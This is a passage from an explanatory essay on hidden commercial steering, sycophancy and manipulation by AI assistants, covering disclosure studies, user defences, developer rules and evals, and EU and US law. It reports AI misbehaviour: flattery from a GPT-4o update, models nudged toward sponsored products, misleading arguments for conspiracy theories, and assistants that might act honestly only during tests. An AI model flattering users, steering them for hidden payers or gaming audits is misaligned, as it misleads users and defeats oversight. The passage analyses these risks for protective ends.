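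When these advisers kept quiet about their incentive, 42% of choosers picked B, compared with 76% when the researchers made the advisers disclose it in writing. With more valuable prizes, the figures were 30% and 75%. Among choosers whose adviser recommended B, those who got the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. They seem to have taken the disclosure as a request for a favour.

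In a third experiment, 53% of choosers who learned about the incentive from the researchers picked B, compared with 75% of those who learned about it from their adviser. Sah and colleagues also found that the pressure eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

These differences may explain why disclosure worked so much better in the two AI experiments, where the information came from a card or the chat window and no one sat across the table hoping for a prize. People probably feel less obliged to software than to a stranger who is watching them choose. But a company could restore some of the pressure by having a friendly assistant mention that it relies on commissions to stay free. A user who has grown attached to the assistant might then find it hard to refuse its recommendations, although none of these experiments tested this.

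Disclosing a conflict of interest can also mislead readers by making a writer seem more expert. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that this could make a blogger more persuasive, though the effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) concludes that policy should aim to remove conflicts of interest and not just reveal them.

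### What users can do for themselves

Users can check an answer elsewhere. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, people who clicked the verification button trusted the false health advice less. But many people won't check unless something prompts them to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports three studies in which some people could consult an AI that gave wrong advice. When no money was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it and got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. Paying people for accuracy made them more willing to rely on their own judgement, but the AI still influenced them.

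A more practical defence is to ask the assistant for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models whose operator had gently steered them towards sponsored products, such as a flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Of the short requests that a user could add to a question, asking for a table worked best. It cut sponsored recommendations about 47-fold in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models, probably because a table puts the prices side by side.

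The man with the bad back could try this by asking for a table of painkillers with their active ingredients, prices and risks for someone on lisinopril. He would see that branded and unbranded paracetamol contain the same drug. The defence has limits, though. The operator in these tests only nudged the models, and a company could write a firmer instruction or have the assistant leave the cheapest product out of the table.

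### Training models to admit ignorance

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers to discourage invented facts. Training can also reward "I don't know" directly. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" *r* points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. That threshold is 50% for *r* = 0 and 75% for *r* = 0.5.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for admitting ignorance can significantly reduce wrong answers without lowering performance much, particularly in larger models. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed reward gives the model a single tolerance for risk. Someone doing a pub quiz wants the model's best guess, while someone asking about a drug dose may want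 an answer only if the model is nearly certain. An earlier method let people state the confidence they required, but models did not learn to behave differently at different levels. The second paper proposes a method meant to fix this.

Models can also become too cautious. *CalibraRL* (2026) found that a model that answers from retrieved documents sometimes said "I don't know" to questions it usually answered correctly when it tried. The model's confidence also differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average.

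As assistants make fewer errors, users may trust them more blindly and check less, which Li and colleagues call the "accuracy paradox." The remaining errors could then do more harm.

### Developers' rules and tests

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. The first version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the defaults "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Under a later version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. Businesses that build on the model can override most of the guidelines, but not those that OpenAI sets for the whole platform. How well a rule protects a business's customers therefore depends on whether the business can override it.

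Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. The version published in January 2026 is unusually explicit about paltering. It tells Claude not to create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It also tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to treat any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Businesses can restrict what Claude does for their customers but may not turn it against those customers' basic interests.

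Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes a revision of OpenAI's Model Spec under which models should be a "firm sounding board" and not dole out praise. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o after publishing that revision.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short test conversations to measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the company's rules for them. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The rules cover everything from honesty to writing style, so not every failure involved misleading a user. The tests used simple everyday requests that didn't try to trick the models, and an OpenAI model graded the responses. *SpecEval* (2025) examines whether models from several developers follow their developers' published rules, which is a useful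 check on companies that grade themselves.

After withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a launch. These changes should catch another failure as blatant as April 2025's, but might miss subtler ones, as standard tests often did in experiments by Williams and colleagues. Developers can also instruct a model to be accurate. This greatly weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories, though the model still sometimes used true statements misleadingly.

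Some developers also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. The threshold concerns models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm on a large scale. It might apply to a model that could swing an election, but a paid mention of paracetamol would fall far below it. OpenAI, by contrast, had dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework that April and left it to measures such as the Model Spec.

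### Owners with something to hide

Most of these safeguards depend on the company wanting its assistant to be honest. If it doesn't, a safeguard helps only if it can expose what the company is hiding or make hiding it too risky.

| Safeguard | What it can reveal | How a dishonest owner could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | Standing instructions that the company admits to | Publish one prompt and run another |
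| "Sponsored" labels | Payments that the company declares | Leave the label off |
| Outside tests of the answers | A brand or slant that turns up too often | Behave well during tests |
| Audits with access to prompts, contracts and training data | Hidden instructions and payments | Keep records from the auditor |
| Duty of loyalty | Nothing by itself, but a court could demand documents | Count on nobody suing |
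| Publicly run assistant | Whatever the public body chooses or has to publish | The owner is now a government, with its own interests |

Publishing an assistant's system prompts can help people trace a failure, but it doesn't prevent one. Grok praised Hitler two months after xAI began publishing its system prompts. Published prompts may also not reveal commercial steering at all, because software can add an instruction to a single question, as the advertising chatbot built by Tang and colleagues did whenever it picked a product.

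Labels have a similar weakness. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes labelling an answer when the pages it draws on show clear commercial signals, such as affiliate links or sponsorship tags. This would catch advertisers who are honest or careless, but not a manufacturer that paid the assistant's owner directly, because that payment would leave no signal on any web page. Even accurate labels may not help much, since "Sponsored" labels barely reduced sales in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. *LLMAdBench* (2026) notes that researchers have done little systematic work on the effects of disclosure in AI answers.

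Outside tests depend less on the owner's honesty, but a company might recognise the auditor and have its assistant give unbiased answers during the test. Volkswagen did something similar for years with diesel car software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions while they ran. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and copying real users' questions. The best chance of exposing a hidden payment comes from combining audits that have legal powers to demand contracts and instructions with protection for employees who report misconduct.

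A duty of loyalty, by contrast, forbids the conflict of interest itself. A lawyer may not secretly take money from the other side, even if the advice turns out to be good, and a doctor who took hidden payments for prescriptions could lose their licence. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's data, calling them "information fiduciaries". Applied to assistants, such a duty would cover even the harmless-looking case where the brand of paracetamol that paid to be recommended is as good as any other. It might also cover flattery that a company discovers in its assistant and chooses to keep, since a loyal adviser has to say unwelcome things.

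Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from what harms users. This conflict seems a good reason for the law to put the duty to users first, but it also suggests that companies would interpret a vague duty as narrowly as they could. Enforcing a duty of loyalty would probably require audits, because a patient can usually name the doctor who gave bad advice and the date of the appointment, while a user of an assistant may never learn that there was anything to complain about.

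Schneier has argued for publicly run AI models as a counterweight to corporate ones. In 2025, Switzerland's federal technology institutes released one called Apertus and documented its training data so that outsiders could inspect it. A public assistant doesn't need to make money by promoting products. But governments have their own reasons to slant answers, as seen in the Chinese models, so independence from ministers would matter as much as public funding. People would also have to use the public assistant, and they may prefer a commercial one that performs better.

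### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act's strictest rule on manipulation is Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only when several conditions are all met.

The first is that the technique must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". An assistant that confuses two drugs uses no such technique. It is less clear whether "purposefully" covers a model that learned to manipulate during training without anyone wanting it to. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, lean towards including such models.

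The technique must then have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The word "effect" means regulators don't have to prove what the company intended, which helps when misleading output emerged from training. But they must show that the technique appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, and that it led to a decision the person would not otherwise have made. This would be hard to show for a single user, because people buy branded painkillers for many reasons. An experiment with a control group could show it for users on average.

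The last condition is that the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". This excludes much of what advertisers would want from an assistant. The man loses very little if a hidden payment leads him to buy a slightly more expensive paracetamol, but the harm to his kidneys could well be significant if it leads him to take ibuprofen with his lisinopril. The Act's preamble adds that common and lawful advertising practices do not by themselves count as harmful manipulation.

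Ordinary EU consumer law probably fits the small cases better. It already bans companies from hiding that someone paid for a product's place in search results. A court might apply that ban to an assistant's list of recommendations, or rely on general rules against misleading customers.

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that these developers should assess and reduce. It defines harmful manipulation mainly as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so, like Google DeepMind's threshold, it is aimed at large-scale harm.

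### Consumer protection in the United States

The main American rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, is much older and shorter. It bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. An omission can be enough, and the commission doesn't have to prove intent or significant harm. A hidden payment for a recommendation seems to fit this definition well, and the commission's endorsement guides already say that advertisers should disclose such connections. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* urges policymakers to state explicitly that these principles apply to AI answers.

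The same rule could give developers' published promises some force. If a company tells the public that its assistant doesn't steer users with an agenda and then sells recommendations, the promise itself may be deceptive.

The law is weaker on enforcement. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, and consumers can't sue under the Act, although many state laws let them sue over similar conduct. The commission also has to find out about the payment before it can act. Section 5 covers commerce, and American courts strongly protect political speech, so the section offers little help when an owner slants answers about politics.

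Companies may also have to pay for unintentional errors. Li and colleagues mention an Air Canada passenger who was wrongly told by the airline's chatbot that he could apply for a discount after his flight. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. He could prove his case because he had a screenshot of the chatbot's advice, which the airline's written policy contradicted. Few people who get bad advice about their health or pension will have such clear evidence.

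### The cost of rejecting good advice

All of these safeguards could make people so cautious that they ignore sound advice. Yazan and colleagues argue that rejecting correct advice can do as much harm as accepting wrong advice, and that researchers have studied it less.

In some settings, rejecting correct AI advice may already be a more common mistake than accepting wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and followed wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. These percentages have different bases, so they don't show how many answers the teams lost each way. Teams were much more likely to reject correct advice from one AI when another agreed with their wrong answer. Consulting a second assistant can therefore make matters worse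 if people listen only to the one that agrees with them.

Disclosure can also make honest persuaders less effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people, and that fully disclosing intent could weaken a truthful campaign as well as a misleading one. Their participants also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. A health service that disclosed that its assistant would encourage vaccination might persuade fewer people than one that didn't.

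Experiments on warnings should therefore include an honest assistant as well as a manipulative one, and count how often people reject good advice. Smith and colleagues could have measured this by showing occasional false alerts to people who were getting sound advice. An alert that prevented most manipulation but made a tenth of users ignore a correct warning about their medicines might do more harm than good, depending on how common manipulation is. If severe cases are as rare as they appeared in ordinary conversations with Claude, even a fairly accurate detector would raise more false alarms than correct ones. For example, if one conversation in 1,300 was manipulative, a detector that caught every case and wrongly flagged only 1% of other conversations would raise about 13 false alarms for each real case.
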